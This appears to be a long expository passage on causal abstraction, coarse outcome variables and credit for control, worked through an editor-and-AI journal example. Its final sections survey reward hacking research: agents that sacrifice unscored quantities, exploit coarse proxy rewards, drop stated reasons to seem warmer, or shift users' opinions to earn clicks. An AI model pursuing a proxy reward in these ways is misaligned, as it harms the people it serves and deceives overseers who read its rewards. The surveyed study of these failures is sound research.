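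The cause has definite effects on all four results, so the preference for detail is a reason to keep them separate. But e₃ is always twice as likely as e₄, unless the cause is c₁, when neither can happen. Choosing c₂ instead of c₃ triples the chance of each. Someone who controls the cause can therefore change how likely it is that one of the two happens, but not how likely e₃ is relative to e₄. For this reason, Eberhardt and colleagues suggest an optional further step, which merges e₃ and e₄ into one result with probability 0 under c₁, 0.9 under c₂ and 0.3 under c₃.

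Measuring influence in bits shows why this merger is harmless. Suppose the cause takes each of its three values equally often. The figures for the full variable and two coarser ones are:

| Outcome variable | Total (bits) | Influence of the cause (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four results separate | 1.93 | 1.12 | 58% |
| e₃ and e₄ merged | 1.57 | 1.12 | 71% |
| e₂, e₃ and e₄ merged | 0.92 | 0.92 | 100% |

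If we know that either e₃ or e₄ happened, also knowing the cause doesn't help us tell which. Merging them therefore reduces the total uncertainty without reducing the cause's influence.

In the last row, merging continues until the cause determines the outcome, another option that Eberhardt and colleagues mention. c₁ always produces e₁, and the other two values never do. The cause's share rises to 100%, but its influence falls by a fifth of a bit because the merged variable no longer shows that switching from c₂ to c₃ raises the chance of e₂ from 10% to 70%. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that proportionality weighs against this kind of lossy compression, though a modeller might accept the loss for a simpler description.

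The rule that Eberhardt and colleagues give for harmless mergers needs a small correction. It merges two results if switching between any two cause values multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and it skips comparisons that would involve dividing by zero. But no cause value makes both e₁ and e₂ possible, so the rule skips every comparison between them and merges them by default. That can't be the intention, because the choice between c₁ and c₂ decides whether e₁ happens. A version that avoids the problem merges two results only if the probability of one is a fixed positive multiple of the probability of the other under every cause value:

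P(eᵢ | do(c)) = k · P(eⱼ | do(c)) for every c

The results e₃ and e₄ meet this condition with k = 2, and no other pair in the example meets it.

In real data, the ratio between two results will almost never stay exactly the same across all values of the cause, and two causes will almost never have exactly the same effect. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, note that exact matching may group nothing if every detailed state has a different effect. They show that some partitions satisfy the matching rule approximately, in an averaged sense, but someone still has to decide how close the approximation must be.

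### Two best variables for one cause

Even with exact probabilities, there may be no single best outcome variable. In the other numerical example from Eberhardt and colleagues, one cause value covers two detailed states. The first state gives four results the probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

To make this concrete, suppose the cause is a drug that comes in two formulations under one name, and the results are whether patients recover and whether they get a headache:

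| | Recovery, headache | Recovery, no headache | No recovery, headache | No recovery, no headache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Formulation 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under either formulation, half the patients recover and half get a headache. "Taking the drug" therefore has a definite effect on recovery and on headaches separately, but not on the two together, because recovery usually comes without a headache under formulation 1 and with one under formulation 2.

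Both variables are as fine as they can be, because splitting the cells of either one further would make the drug's effect indefinite. Neither is a refinement of the other, so a preference for detail doesn't help in choosing between them. A doctor might choose recovery because patients care more about it, but that reason doesn't come from the probabilities.

### The editor's outcome and the AI's

Eberhardt and colleagues consider one cause at a time, so applying their method to two rival actors goes beyond their paper. Suppose the journal's AI chooses its wording with fixed probabilities and without seeing the editor's verdict. The verdict then has a definite effect on the exact text. But the editor can't change the relative chances of the eight approval texts, or of the eight rejection texts, so the method merges each group into a single outcome and leaves only the verdict. If the editor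 also approves at a fixed rate, applying the method to the AI leaves only the wording.

The fixed multiple matters here. If the AI picks wording 1 half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen, approval in wording 1 is seven times as likely as approval in any other wording. The older matching rule requires equal probabilities, so it would keep approval in wording 1 separate, as if the editor had some control over that wording.

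We can reach the same results without assuming any probabilities for the other actor. "Approve" then covers eight detailed situations, one for each wording the AI might choose. These lead to eight different texts, so approving has no definite effect on the exact text. The verdict is the finest variable on which the editor's choice has a definite effect, and the wording is again the finest one for the AI.

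These two treatments of the other actor can disagree when one actor's choice matters only after a particular choice by the other. Suppose the journal uses a single standard letter for every rejection, and the AI's wording appears only in approvals. There are now nine possible texts. If the editor approves half the time, each wording gives its own approval a probability of 1/2 and the rejection letter a probability of 1/2. No two texts have probabilities in a fixed ratio across the wordings, so the AI's best outcome variable separates all nine. If we leave the editor's decision open, wording 3 may lead to the approval in wording 3 or to the rejection letter, so those two texts must share a cell. The same is true for every other wording, so all nine texts end up in one cell and the AI has no meaningful outcome variable.

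Both answers are reasonable. The AI has 1.5 bits of influence over the nine texts if it picks its wordings equally often, but it lacks the ability to control any set of them, because the editor can always reject its wording. The method has to use one of these notions of control, and anyone applying it must first decide how to treat the other actor.

In the original case with sixteen texts, where the two treatments agree, the method still doesn't show who had more control. It selects the verdict for the editor and the wording for the AI, and each actor has 100% of the influence over the variable selected for it. This happens whenever the results reveal which option an actor chose, because the method then leaves exactly one cell for each option, which makes the outcome variable a copy of the actor's own choice. Asking who controlled the verdict is then almost the same as asking who controlled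 the editor's decision.

### One variable for both actors

A natural compromise is to combine the verdict and the wording into one variable. Chalupka and colleagues define the product of two partitions as the coarsest partition that refines both. Here the product is the exact text, over which the editor has 25% of the influence and the AI has 75%.

The simulated neurons are an example where such a combination works well. Whether an image contains a horizontal bar has a definite effect on the pulse, and whether it contains a vertical bar has one on the rhythm. A vertical bar has no definite effect on the pulse, whose probability is 0.8 if the image also contains a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. Chalupka and colleagues call two such causes non-interacting if the probability of each combination of effects is the product of the separate probabilities, so an image with both bars produces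 both a pulse and a rhythm with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Combining the two cause variables and the two effect variables then gives a complete description of how the images affect the neurons.

The editor and the AI fit this pattern if we treat their pair of choices as the image. The verdict depends only on the editor and the wording only on the AI, so a variable that combines verdict and wording keeps everything that either the editor or the AI can affect. But Chalupka and colleagues warn that almost all possible systems contain no separate causes of this kind, so the journal's division of labour is unusual.

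When choices interact, the product can leave out everything of interest. Suppose we record only whether the tone suited the verdict. If the editor and the AI each choose their options equally often, neither alone has any influence on this outcome. The method then merges "match" and "clash" into one cell for the editor and does the same for the AI, so the product of the two variables also has only one cell. To capture what the editor and the AI determine jointly, we would have to treat them as a single cause, and then we could no longer compare them.

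The product also works against the purpose of merging results. The exact text includes differences in wording that the editor can't affect and a verdict that the AI can't affect. Eberhardt and colleagues warn of "a false sense of precision" when an outcome variable draws distinctions that the cause has no control over. The exact text includes 3 bits of such irrelevant detail for the editor and 1 bit for the AI.

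The 25–75 split also depends on how finely we describe the results. Suppose the eight wordings form four pairs that each differ only by a comma. If we don't count the comma as part of the result, the AI's best outcome variable has four cells instead of eight. Its product with the verdict has eight cells, and the shares become 33% for the editor and 67% for the AI. Taking the product treats the actors alike once we have settled on a set of detailed results, but we need some other basis for deciding whether that set should distinguish wordings that differ only by a comma.

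### Do the variables come first?

In *Against proportionality* (2012), Shapiro and Sober object to the idea that a causal statement must mention no more than was needed to produce the effect. They argue that a full causal claim is contrastive, with the form "this rather than that caused this rather than that". For example, a pigeon pecked rather than refraining because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, but not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. On this view, "scarlet caused the pecking" can be true, given a suitable contrast.

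This is a strong objection to making proportionality a condition of truth, but it doesn't rule out other versions of the requirement. In *Chapter 8*, on proportionality, Woodward (2021) argues that true causal claims needn't be proportional but that proportional ones are sometimes more informative. Someone who knows that red targets make the pigeon peck and others don't can predict what it will do with scarlet, crimson, cyan or green targets, while someone who knows only about scarlet and cyan can't predict its response to other colors. Eberhardt and colleagues can also accept the objection, since they already count pecking as an effect of scarlet food.

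Contrasts are useful for the journal too, because they make the choice of outcome explicit. The author received an approval in wording 3. The editor's choice explains why it was not a rejection in the same wording, and the AI's choice explains why the approval was not in wording 4. Explaining why it was not a rejection in wording 4 takes both choices. But the contrast we choose determines which actor gets the credit, so we still face the same problem as when choosing an outcome variable.

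Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues more generally that proportionality can't select the right level of description until something else has limited the variables. Woodward earlier defined proportionality as a match between changes in the cause and changes in the effect. A variable with only the values scarlet and cyan passes this test as well as one with the values red and non-red, because switching from scarlet to cyan always stops the pigeon pecking.

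We might reply that scarlet and cyan leave out most of the colours. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, requires a variable's values to cover every possibility relevant in the context. If the targets come from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, those two values are enough. In an ordinary setting they aren't, and a variable with the values red and non-red is the better choice. McDonald accepts that which cause is proportional therefore depends on the background possibilities as well as on the effect.

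Franklin-Hall argues that requiring a variable to cover every possible cause goes too far in the other direction. The pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. Such a variable would have the value "red target, or food, or tickling, or brain stimulation", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. Similarly, ecologists who explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would instead have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

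Preferring causes that work under a wide range of background conditions might help, because a long list of alternatives depends on more conditions than any single item on it. For example, a red target works only if there is light, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. Franklin-Hall replies that we can always write those conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The theory allows this variable, even though it is even less like anything a scientist would say.

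Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, disagrees and argues that a theory based on interventions can account for our preference for moderately abstract explanations. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the survey's companion, describes a reply by Woodward, who would use separate variables for things we can manipulate independently and that work through different pathways. Tickling and red targets would then never share a variable. This seems the most practical answer and is close to what scientists do, but as the survey notes, it needs a precise account of when two pathways differ.

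Franklin-Hall mentions two other kinds of limit. One admits only variables that correspond to natural divisions in the world. The other appeals to human interests, as in John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables we can manipulate. The survey raises a difficulty for the first kind. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and yellow things, and physicists discover that only red and yellow things reflect a certain kind of particle, which the pigeon's eyes can't detect. "Red or yellow" would then be a natural category, but it would still seem an artificial way to describe what made the pigeon peck at a red target.

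These arguments are about causes, but a version of the problem affects outcomes too. Eberhardt and colleagues avoid the scarlet-and-cyan difficulty because each of their outcome variables must cover every result in the space of detailed effects. But they take that space as given, and changing it can completely change an actor's best outcome variable.

Suppose the journal's editor starts rewriting every notice, so that the AI's wording never appears in print. If the detailed results are the published notices, the AI makes no difference to them, and its best outcome variable has a single cell. Now suppose the server logs which wording the AI drafted. If we count the log as part of the result, the AI's best outcome variable has eight cells again, and the AI has 3 bits of influence over it. The editor's best outcome variable is the verdict in both cases. The AI therefore appears to control something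 only if we count the log as part of the result, and we cannot use the probabilities or the preference for detail to decide whether to count it.

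## When a coarse causal model agrees with a fine one

The result of one choice is often the cause of something else. For example, a diet changes a patient's cholesterol, which then affects the heart. Merging results into coarser categories can therefore create problems when we later treat the merged result as a cause.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a made-up example. Blood contains two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Each can be high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low:

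| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium could produce a 10% or an 80% chance of heart disease, depending on the mix of HDL and LDL. In the population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48%. Compared with that rate, the same intervention could greatly lower or greatly raise the patient's risk. Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of intervention an ambiguous manipulation.

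Observation doesn't reveal the problem. Among people who already have medium total cholesterol, about 61% have heart disease, but that figure is an average over two very different groups. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal it either, because the result would depend on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changed. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that this happened in real diet experiments. Some found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that raising it reduced heart disease.

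Whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 30% whenever the total is medium. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, in the sense of the previous section. But it still has no definite effect on another disease, whose chance is 20% if HDL is low and 90% if HDL is high. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes that an intervention can be well defined for one effect and ill defined for another, so an ambiguous effect on heart disease is no reason to stop using total cholesterol altogether.

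The same ambiguity affects research in economics and public health. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) examines studies that use an instrument, meaning something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. One study used restaurant prices as an instrument to estimate the effect of calories on body mass index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra 100 calories a day raises the index by 0.3 if people eat them in restaurants and by 0.1 if they eat them at home. If restaurant prices change only what people eat in restaurants, the estimate will be 0.3, which is three times the effect per 100 calories of a policy that changes what people eat at home.

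Tsao and colleagues show that an instrumental-variable estimate of an aggregate's effect is correct if every component has the same effect per unit, or if the policy changes the components in a way that matches how the instrument changes them. They consider the second condition highly contrived. They also argue that any causal claim about an aggregate depends on an assumption about how its components will change, which researchers usually leave unstated.

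### Intervening first or coarsening first

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the lesson of the cholesterol studies into a general requirement. There are two ways to predict the coarse result of an intervention. We can intervene in the fine model and then coarsen the result, or we can coarsen the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. The models are consistent if both routes lead to the same probabilities for every allowed intervention i:

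τ(P_fine under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

Here τ maps each fine state to a coarse one, and ω maps each fine intervention to a coarse one.

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if this equation holds and ω meets two further conditions. Every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the fine model, so that it can be carried out. The function ω must also preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention adds to another, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. This second condition can fail when we replace two variables with their sum. Suppose the first variable is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting the second variable to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second fine intervention adds to the first, but their coarse counterparts conflict because the sum can't be fixed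 at both 1 and 0.

The two ways of setting total cholesterol to medium give different chances of heart disease. A coarse model has only one probability for each intervention, so total cholesterol fails the basic equation.

This difficulty did not arise with the Cartesian frames described earlier, because coarsening a frame relabels the results without changing either party's options. If we merge only final results, each coarse probability is a sum of fine ones, so the two routes always agree. They may disagree when we merge things that have effects of their own.

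Even then, merging is sometimes harmless. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for averages in a linear system. Suppose n causes W₁, …, Wₙ act on m effects Z₁, …, Zₘ, where each unit of cause j adds A_ij to effect i and each effect also has some random noise Fᵢ:

Zᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij Wⱼ + Fᵢ

If every cause adds the same total amount a across all the effects, then the average effect depends on the causes only through their average:

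Z̄ = (an/m) W̄ + F̄

Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m. The correct value, an/m, appears in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018).

For example, suppose two pumps fill three tanks and every litre pumped ends up in a tank, so a = 1. If the pumps deliver 3 and 9 litres, they deliver 6 on average. The tanks receive 12 litres in total, or 4 on average, which is two-thirds of 6. Swapping the pumps' amounts may change which tank is fullest, but the tanks' average is still 4.

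Now suppose the second pump's pipe leaks half its water. Delivering 12 litres through the first pump alone gives the tanks an average of 4 litres, while delivering 12 through the second alone gives them an average of 2. The pumps' average is 6 litres in both cases, so it no longer has a single effect on the tanks' average.

The theorem also relies on limiting the interventions to setting all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. If someone set one pump and left the other to vary at random, the pumps' average would also vary, so this action would not correspond to setting the average to any value. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that all their examples depend on such limits.

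### Closing the loopholes

The test for an exact transformation depends on the chosen interventions and probabilities, so it can be too easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern show that two completely unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if each model has one state with probability 1 and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing.

A less extreme version could occur at the journal. Suppose a coarse model includes only the editor's verdict and whether the tone of the notice suits it, and gives the tone a 50% chance of being suitable whatever the verdict. If the AI picks warm and cool wordings equally often, and the only allowed interventions are on the verdict, this model is an exact transformation of the full one. But if the AI picked warm wordings three-quarters of the time, the tone would suit 75% of approvals and only 25% of rejections, revealing an effect of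 the editor's verdict that the even mix had hidden.

Beckers and Halpern's first repair is the uniform transformation, which requires that for every probability distribution over the fine model's background conditions, some distribution for the coarse model makes the transformation exact. The coin-toss model does not meet this requirement.

Even with a uniform transformation, a modeller can still match interventions in misleading ways. Suppose two models each contain the variables X₁ and X₂, which can be 0 or 1. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in the other they are independent. The copying model allows interventions only on X₁, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If we match "set X₁ to 1" in the copying model with "set both to 1" in the independent one, the results always agree, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

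An assistant who copies the editor's decisions would look the same as one who ignores the editor but receives identical orders from the publisher, which is a serious problem for anyone asking who has control.

Beckers and Halpern prevent this with a stricter relation, τ-abstraction, in which the function τ between states determines how interventions correspond. Fixing some fine variables counts as fixing a coarse variable only if τ maps the fine states that remain possible onto exactly the coarse states that remain possible. In the example, the states are the same in both models, so "set X₁ to 1" can correspond only to itself. The definition also requires every coarse state to correspond to some fine state. Without that condition, a supposedly coarse model could contain an extra variable with no counterpart in the fine model.

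A modeller could still leave out inconvenient interventions. In another of their examples, the fine model contains an object's mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse model contains its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass alone doesn't fix either energy, since the velocity and height could be anything, so this intervention counts as doing nothing in the coarse model. Yet doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy. The inconsistency disappears if we allow only interventions that set all three fine variables together.

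A strong τ-abstraction removes this freedom. The modeller must include every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, even if that counterpart is doing nothing, and every possible intervention on the coarse variables must correspond to a fine one. The energy model is not a strong τ-abstraction, and neither is a model that describes a grid of pixels by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves overlap, so one can't be entirely black while the other is entirely white.

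The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires each coarse variable to summarise its own separate group of fine variables, though the modeller may leave some fine variables out. For example, a coarse model could replace 99 individual votes with the vote totals of three groups, and replace the overall count with the name of the winning side. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most common in practice, and suspect that almost every strong abstraction is constructive. They still see a use for the weaker definitions, since some very useful variables, such as energy in physics, fail the stricter tests.

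### Measuring how far two models disagree

Few coarse models of real systems are exactly consistent with a finer one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model of the equatorial Pacific. The fine version contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many locations. The coarse version has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The coarse version's predictions are informative but only approximately right.

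The natural measure of error is the distance between the results of the two routes, but there are several ways to combine these distances across interventions. Beckers and colleagues use the largest distance. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) does the same, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) instead allows an average over a chosen distribution of interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also combines errors across environments, because a coarse model that works under some background conditions may fail under others.

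Judging coarse models by their largest error can favor a different model than judging them by their average error. Suppose ten diets produce medium total cholesterol. Nine do so by raising LDL and carry an 80% chance of heart disease, while the tenth carries a 10% chance. A coarse model that predicts 80% for all ten is exactly right for nine and wrong by 70 percentage points for the tenth, so its average error is 7 points. A model that predicts 45% is wrong by 35 points for every diet, so its average error is five times as large but its largest error is half as large. A health agency planning for a whole population might reasonably prefer the 80% model, but someone on the tenth diet would have good reason to object.

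Neither way of combining errors is enough to choose a level of description. Zennaro and colleagues coarsen a model of smoking and lung cancer and calculate an error of about 0.385. They note that a one-variable model has zero error because it includes no effect of one variable on another. To penalise such empty models, they propose measures of information loss. One of these spreads the coarse model's predicted probability for each cell evenly over the fine states in that cell, then compares the result with the fine model's prediction.

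### Tests on systems with known explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten simulated systems to test more than thirty ways of scoring a coarse explanation. Each system has a detailed model, an accepted coarse explanation, and deliberately broken versions of that explanation. The systems include gas particles described by gas laws, individual predators and prey described by population equations, and transistor voltages described as logic gates. A good measure should give valid explanations a rescaled score of at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15.

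Measures that compared the two models under interventions separated valid from invalid explanations most reliably. Measures that compared only the models' outputs, or how much information their variables carried, did much worse.

The researchers then designed six subtle failures that are invisible without interventions or appear only under particular ones, and ran each test 100 times. Only their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the gap between the two routes over randomly chosen interventions, while also disturbing the variables that the coarse model leaves out. Without these disturbances, it missed two failures. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected only two.

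Changing the variables that a model leaves out can reveal errors in the model. In the journal example, suppose a faulty template that the AI rarely chooses prints a rejection whatever the editor chooses. A model that includes only the editor's choice and the printed verdict would then be wrong. Testers might never find the fault if they changed only the editor's choice, but they would soon find it if they also changed the wording.

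About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, though the gas simulation needed more. In a separate experiment with small networks resembling language models, Méloux and colleagues found that rarer errors take more interventions to detect. If an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed is roughly proportional to 1/p.

These tests are good evidence that the measure can detect a wrong explanation. But each system came with an explanation that the researchers had already accepted as correct, so the tests don't show whether the measure can choose between two correct explanations. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a bad explanation could pass if the function from fine states to coarse ones were contrived enough.

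### Which of two averages drives the other

Merging variables can change the direction of a causal relationship as well as its size. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an example with four variables and two equations, Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are a human analyst's forecasts of sales and costs, and Y₁ and Y₂ are an AI system's forecasts of the same quantities. The AI copies the analyst's sales forecast, and the analyst copies the AI's cost forecast.

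In this detailed model, it is clear who leads on each subject. Now suppose we describe each party only by the average of its two forecasts. The averages are always equal unless someone intervenes, so watching them gives no clue about who is following whom. Four possible interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Change in analyst's average | Change in AI's average |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the analyst's sales forecast by 2 | +1 | +1 |
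| Raise the AI's sales forecast by 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise the AI's cost forecast by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise the analyst's cost forecast by 2 | +1 | 0 |

An auditor who can change only the sales forecasts will find that changing the analyst's average changes the AI's, but not the reverse, and will conclude that the analyst drives the AI. An auditor who can change only the cost forecasts will conclude that the AI drives the analyst. Both are right about the effects of the interventions available to them.

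If an auditor can change all four forecasts, raising the analyst's average by 1 has no single effect on the AI's average. The auditor can raise it by adding 2 + c to the analyst's sales forecast and subtracting c from the analyst's cost forecast, where c is any number. The AI's average then changes by 1 + c/2, so it rises by 1 if c is 0, stays the same if c is −2, and falls by 1 if c is −4.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that causal direction depends on which actions are available as well as on the system. They propose defining it by a set of elementary actions, so that X causes Y if every action in the set either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

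Suppose players can replace a red ball in an urn with a blue one, or a blue one with a red one, and can also add or remove red balls. The number of blue balls then counts as a cause of the number of red ones, because no single action changes only the number of blue balls. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this interpretation seems a bit artificial.

Suppose the cost forecasts never change and interventions are allowed only on the sales forecasts. A coarse model in which the analyst's average drives the AI's is then an exact transformation of the detailed model. If we instead fix the sales forecasts and allow interventions only on costs, a coarse model with the opposite causal direction is also an exact transformation. But neither coarse model meets the stricter definition of a τ-abstraction. As with the object's mass, setting one forecast doesn't fix the average, so it counts as no intervention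 in the coarse model even though it changes the average. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, observes more generally that some definitions allow a coarse model to drop or even reverse causal links.

Both responses imply that the question of whether the analyst or the AI drives the other is incomplete. We can complete it by listing the actions we have in mind, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest, or by asking about sales and costs separately. Asking separately seems better when we have the detailed forecasts, because the answers then don't depend on what an auditor can change. For something like a price index, the details may not be available, so listing the actions may be the only option.

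### Consistent models that name different controllers

None of these papers applies the consistency requirement to two actors competing for credit, but the example of the editor and the AI is simple enough to check by hand. The full model contains the editor's verdict V, the AI's wording W and the exact text T = (V, W). A verdict model keeps only V and the printed verdict, which always equals V, while a wording model keeps only W and the printed wording, which always equals W.

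In the verdict model, the two routes agree for every kind of intervention:

- Setting V to "approve" leads to a printed approval by either route.
- Setting W to 3 counts as doing nothing in the verdict model, and in the full model it has no effect on the verdict.
- Setting both V and W counts as setting V, and the printed verdict is the same either way.
- Replacing the printed text counts as replacing the printed verdict, and the editor's choice stays the same in both models.

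The routes agree whatever probabilities we assign to the two actors' choices. Each variable in the verdict model also summarises a different fine variable, so the model is a constructive abstraction and meets the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions. The wording model meets it too, by the same argument with V and W exchanged. The editor completely controls the outcome in one model, and the AI does in the other.

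Consistency rules out some descriptions of the journal. Suppose we count the friendly choices the editor and the AI made in total, with approval and warm wording each counting as one. Setting this count to 1 could mean a cool approval or a warm rejection, so it has no single effect on the verdict, just as medium total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart. Without deciding which outcome matters, we can therefore dismiss the claim that one friendly choice gets the author an approval. We can't dismiss the claims that the editor controlled the verdict and that the AI controlled the wording, because both are well defined and true.

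Choosing between the verdict model and the wording model requires some other criterion. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. The measure of information loss from Zennaro and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two models in the standard case. If the editor approves half of all submissions and the AI picks the eight wordings equally often, spreading probability evenly over the texts in each cell recovers the full model's predictions exactly, so both coarse models have a loss of zero.

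If the editor approves 99 submissions in 100, the measure now favours the verdict model, in which the editor has control, even though an editor who approves almost everything has very little influence in bits. Setting the wording to 3 produces an approval 99% of the time, but the reconstruction from the wording model splits the probability equally between approval and rejection. The verdict model still has no loss, because the AI still picks its wordings evenly. Zennaro and colleagues warn that spreading probability evenly over fine states may be physically meaningless.

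## Rewards defined on coarse outcomes

Anyone who trains an AI agent by reward has to choose how to describe its results, even if no causal model favours one description. A reward function gives each result a number, and training makes behaviour that earns higher numbers more common. The function therefore defines an outcome variable in which results with equal rewards share a cell.

Suppose the journal rewards its AI with 1 for a warm notice and 0 for a cool one. This divides the sixteen texts into two cells of eight. If the AI picks each of its eight wordings equally often, it has 3 bits of influence over the exact text but only 1 bit over its reward. The other 2 bits are its choice among the four wordings in each tone, which doesn't affect the reward. The editor's verdict doesn't affect it either, because a warm rejection and a warm approval both get 1.

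A reward function assigns a value to each cell as well as defining the cells. Rewarding cool notices instead of warm ones would keep the same two cells but train the opposite behaviour. An agent may also consistently produce an effect that isn't scored, if that effect helps it reach a cell with a higher reward. For example, if notices sound warmer when they leave out the reasons for a decision, an AI rewarded for warmth will learn to leave out the reasons.

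### Features that the reward omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as L quantities, and a person wants more of each. Because resources are limited, the quantities cannot all rise forever. The agent's reward increases with only J of them, where J is less than L, and the agent keeps raising its reward for as long as it can.

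Under these assumptions, the agent eventually reduces every omitted quantity to its minimum, because the resources that maintain it could be used to raise the reward instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which this makes the person's utility arbitrarily low, however good the early results were.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two quantities a and b can total at most 100, and the person's utility is log₂ a + log₂ b. The reward is a alone:

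| Reward (a) | Omitted quantity (b) | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 10.6 |
| 95 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | −3.3 |

At first the agent uses spare resources and the person benefits. Once the spare resources run out, every further gain in a reduces b. The reward rises with every row, so a manager who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement.

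The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If a and b didn't compete for resources, raising a would do no harm, and an agent that stopped at the second row would leave the person better off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The first is to let the reward depend on the full state of the world, for instance to keep the omitted quantities where they are. In this example, that would stop the agent at the second row. Penalties on side effects follow the same idea. The second is to let the person revise the reward as the agent acts.

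Later work on this problem doesn't assume competition for resources. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. They prove that if an agent can choose randomly among its behaviours, with any probabilities, every substitute is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is the same for all behaviour.

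Merging two good results is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the true reward is 0 for a poor result, 1 for a fair one and 2 for a good one, and the substitute gives 1 for both fair and good:

| Behaviour | True reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good half the time, poor half the time | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fair 90% of the time, poor 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Switching from the first behaviour to the second nearly doubles the substitute reward but lowers the true one. If each available behaviour produced one result with certainty, the merger would be harmless, because the agent could raise the substitute reward only by ceasing to produce poor results. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that safe simplifications can exist when the agent chooses from a finite set of behaviours. Whether a coarse reward is safe therefore depends on what the agent can do, just as the consistency of a coarse causal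 model depends on the interventions allowed.

Another precaution is to optimise less hard. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a score for how much power people have, but expect it to miss "subtle but potentially important aspects" of power. They therefore have their robot choose higher-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. An action that scores one bit higher is 2^β times as likely, where β is a setting. They compare the choice of β with the trade-off that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work raises for ordinary rewards. A low β protects against errors in the score, but also makes the robot take actions that are correctly scored as harmful more often.

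### What an agent has reason to control

A reward that covers the right final results can still give an agent a reason to change other things on the way to them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal diagrams that include a decision and a reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, with its best decision held fixed, giving X the value it would have had under some other decision would change the agent's expected reward.

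Their graphical test uses only the diagram's arrows. For a diagram with a single decision, some model with those arrows has such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through X. Even when there is such a path, a particular model may not have the incentive.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions, so the system can have an incentive to change those opinions.

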